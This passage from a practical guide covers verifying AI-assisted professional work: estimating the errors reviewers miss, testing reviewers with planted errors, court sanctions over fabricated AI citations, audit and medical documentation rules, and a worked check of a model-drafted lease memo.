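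The estimate is therefore usually a minimum. It can be too high if the reviewers divide the work, with one checking mostly figures and the other mostly law, because they will find few of the same errors. It is also unstable when the numbers are small. If the reviewers in the first example had found five errors in common instead of six, the estimate of remaining errors would have risen from four to seven. Only confirmed errors should count, since false alarms would distort all three numbers.

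### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

A random sample of live work contains too few errors to show how well reviewers find them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items that include 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Planting errors solves this problem. If a manager plants ten errors and the reviewers find seven, their measured detection rate is 70%. With only ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a firm should combine several months of results. Past mistakes by the firm's own model are good ones to plant, because invented errors may be easier to find. The manager should also include some documents without planted errors and count the false alarms.

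The obvious danger is that a planted error reaches a client. These precautions reduce it:

1. Plant errors only in a copy, and store it where nobody can send or file it by accident.
2. Have someone other than the reviewers keep a list of each planted error, its location and the original wording.
3. Tell the reviewers that some documents contain planted errors, but not which ones.
4. When the review ends, reveal the errors, delete the copy and transfer any genuine corrections to the clean original.
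5. Before releasing the document, use software to compare it with the clean original, and account for every difference.

Nobody should plant errors in a live patient record or in any other document that someone might act on before the test ends.

### What courts expect of lawyers

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that its legal claims rest on existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it, after a reasonable inquiry. The Kansas case shows how a court can divide responsibility when several lawyers sign. All five had broken the rule, but the consequences depended on their roles:

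| Role | Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the false passages | Used ChatGPT and did not check the results | $5,000 fine, removal from the case and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer and head of his firm | Signed without reading | $3,000 fine and an order to introduce checking procedures |
| Senior lawyer on holiday | Signed without reading | $3,000 fine |
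| Local lawyer | Read the briefs but did not check the citations | Sanctioned |
| Junior lawyer | Made small edits, with instructions not to review the substance | No further sanction |

The man who wrote the false passages had asked ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting the other side's motion, with supporting cases. That prompt was very leading, but a neutral one would not have excused him from checking the cases. The court objected to his failure to understand the tool and verify its output, not to his use of AI.

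The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI. The court held that a ban without training, enforcement or verification was not enough, particularly when the firm works with outside lawyers whom the ban doesn't cover. It quoted the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which says that managers must set clear policies on generative AI and that supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff comply and receive training.

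In two Delaware decisions from November 2026, judges also treated the people involved differently. In the federal case of the last-minute brief, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, sparing the local counsel, Law360 reports. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, a vice chancellor fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify a brief he had signed but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

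The lawyer in the Chancery case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. In an earlier order in the case, Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote that a lawyer can't meet the duty to verify by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

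Local counsel should not count on the leniency of the Delaware federal court. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered local counsel to pay more than $14,000 for failing to participate meaningfully despite a warning.

These and other rulings require more than a general review of the output:

- Lawyers must read the cases they cite and review their subordinates' work before filing. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes a March decision that rejected a "blame game" in which lawyers said a clerk had filed an earlier draft by mistake.
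- A citation must support the claim as well as exist. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances in one motion of inaccurate quotations, authorities from the wrong jurisdiction or authorities that did not support the point. The opposing side had flagged only one false quotation. One of the two lawyers had to pay $4,000 and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).
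- A correction must fix the substance. In the Chancery case, the lawyer's corrected brief removed the quotation marks from invented statements of law but kept the statements.
- Someone must read the final version from beginning to end. In a patent case, a lawyer edited an AI draft by jumping between sections and missed a one-page section that contradicted his client's position. The judge, Choe-Groves, in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, imposed no sanction in August 2026 because he had disclosed the error promptly and taken responsibility.
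- Lawyers may have to show how they checked. Will asked who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the checkers had used and whether their edits had reached the final version. The firm had to produce its written AI policies and explain how it had communicated them. Wright (2025), in *Dorsey v. Jones*, ordered a party suspected of using AI to certify how it had used the technology.

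### What auditors and doctors must be able to show

Auditing standards put more weight on documentation. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what work the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must identify the items tested, who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates. The note "AI output reviewed" would not meet this standard. If a model examined 1,200 invoices, the file should identify those invoices, what the model checked for and how a person tested its results. ISA 220, a related standard on managing audit quality, names automation bias as a threat to an auditor's judgement.

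The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, published guidance in 2024 that holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. Doctors who follow a model's recommendation should be able to explain why, and doctors who depart from it should document their reasons. A doctor who accepts a suggested drug and dose therefore needs a reason why the treatment suits this patient, and finding nothing obviously wrong with the suggestion is not enough. The guidance is advice to state boards, so the binding rules vary by state.

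### A client memo from request to sign-off

The following example is invented, including the times. A company rents a warehouse for $12,000 a month under a lease that runs until 31 December 2029. It asks its lawyer whether it can leave two years early and what that would save. The lawyer writes down a first view and a list of issues, then sends a model the documents with this request:

> I have attached a warehouse lease, its amendments and the correspondence with the landlord. Can the tenant end the lease on 31 December 2027? What would it have to do, and how would the cost compare with staying until 2029? Cite a clause or legal authority for each claim. List any documents these files mention but do not include.

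The model's memo makes 40 claims: four about the lease terms that decide the question, six calculations, 12 statements of law, three recommendations and 15 background facts. The lawyer estimates that a statement of law has a 3% chance of being wrong and that an error would cost $20,000. A check that catches 90% of errors is therefore worth $540, and it costs $20 for six minutes' work. A background fact has perhaps a 5% chance of being wrong, but an error would cost only about $200. Checking it is worth $9 and costs $10, so the lawyer checks only a sample of these facts.

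| Order | Check | Minutes | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the question, a first view and the issues to cover | 15 | Dated note |
| 2 | Collect the documents, send the request and look for missing files | 15 | Prompt, model version, files and full output |
| 3 | Number the claims and mark the 25 critical ones | 15 | Claim log |
| 4 | Check the four lease terms and redo the six calculations | 24 | Clause numbers and spreadsheet |
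| 5 | Read the authorities for the 12 statements of law | 72 | Passage, database and date |
| 6 | Compare the memo with the list of issues and test the recommendations against the facts | 15 | Marked list |
| 7 | Check five random background facts | 15 | How the sample was drawn, and results |
| 8 | Open a second model's review and confirm each finding | 15 | Findings and decisions |
| 9 | Check the remaining background facts if errors have turned up | 27 | Claim log |
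| 10 | Ask for the strongest contrary case and change a decisive fact | 15 | Prompts and replies |
| 11 | Correct the memo, compare the versions and read it all | 25 | Comparison of versions |
| 12 | Sign off | 5 | Name, date and remaining doubts |

The lease terms come first because a mistake there could make the rest of the memo useless. The lawyer finds two. The memo says that the tenant can give notice by email, but the lease requires post. It also puts the fee for leaving early at two months' rent, although a signed amendment raised it to three. With $50,000 of repairs, the saving from leaving is

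24 × $12,000 − 3 × $12,000 − $50,000 = $202,000

and not the $214,000 in the memo.

One of the cited cases is real but concerns residential tenancies, so the lawyer replaces it. Using the list of issues, the lawyer then finds that the output omits a condition that the tenant can leave early only if it has paid all the rent due. The five background facts are correct.

The second model, from a different developer, has reviewed the draft in a new conversation with the same documents. The lawyer waits until now to read its findings so that they don't influence the earlier checks. Three of the nine problems it reports are real. Two are the fee and the method of notice, and the third is a wrong date for one of the landlord's letters, a background fact outside the sample. The lawyer now puts the chance of an error in each of the other nine background facts at 10%. This raises the value of checking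 each one from $9 to $18, which is more than the $10 cost, so the lawyer checks them all.

In another new conversation, the lawyer asks for the strongest argument that the tenant can't leave in 2027. The model cites a letter about an unpaid $3,000 service charge, which the lease counts as rent. The lawyer reads the letter and the clause, then revises the recommendation to have the tenant settle the charge before relying on its right to leave. As a last test, the lawyer restates the problem with the notice arriving in August 2027, and the model correctly answers that this is too late.

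The claim log has one line for each claim. Three of them read:

| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Notice can go by email | Lease, clause 14 | Wrong: post required |
| 3. The fee is two months' rent | Second amendment, clause 3 | Wrong: three months |
| 31. The landlord wrote on 4 May | Landlord's letter | Wrong: 14 May |

Each line also has the checker's initials and the date. The checks and the rest of the lawyer's work took 258 minutes, or about $860 at $200 an hour. The firm also keeps the results of the background sample. It learns little about one memo from five facts, but 20 such memos would give it a sample of 100.

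The lawyer who did the work signs the memo. A partner who also signs should read the four decisive lease terms and the main authorities, not just the log. If the firm later turns the memo into a court filing, each lawyer who signs the filing must verify its authorities, because courts treat that duty as personal and a lawyer can't meet it by relying on the log.
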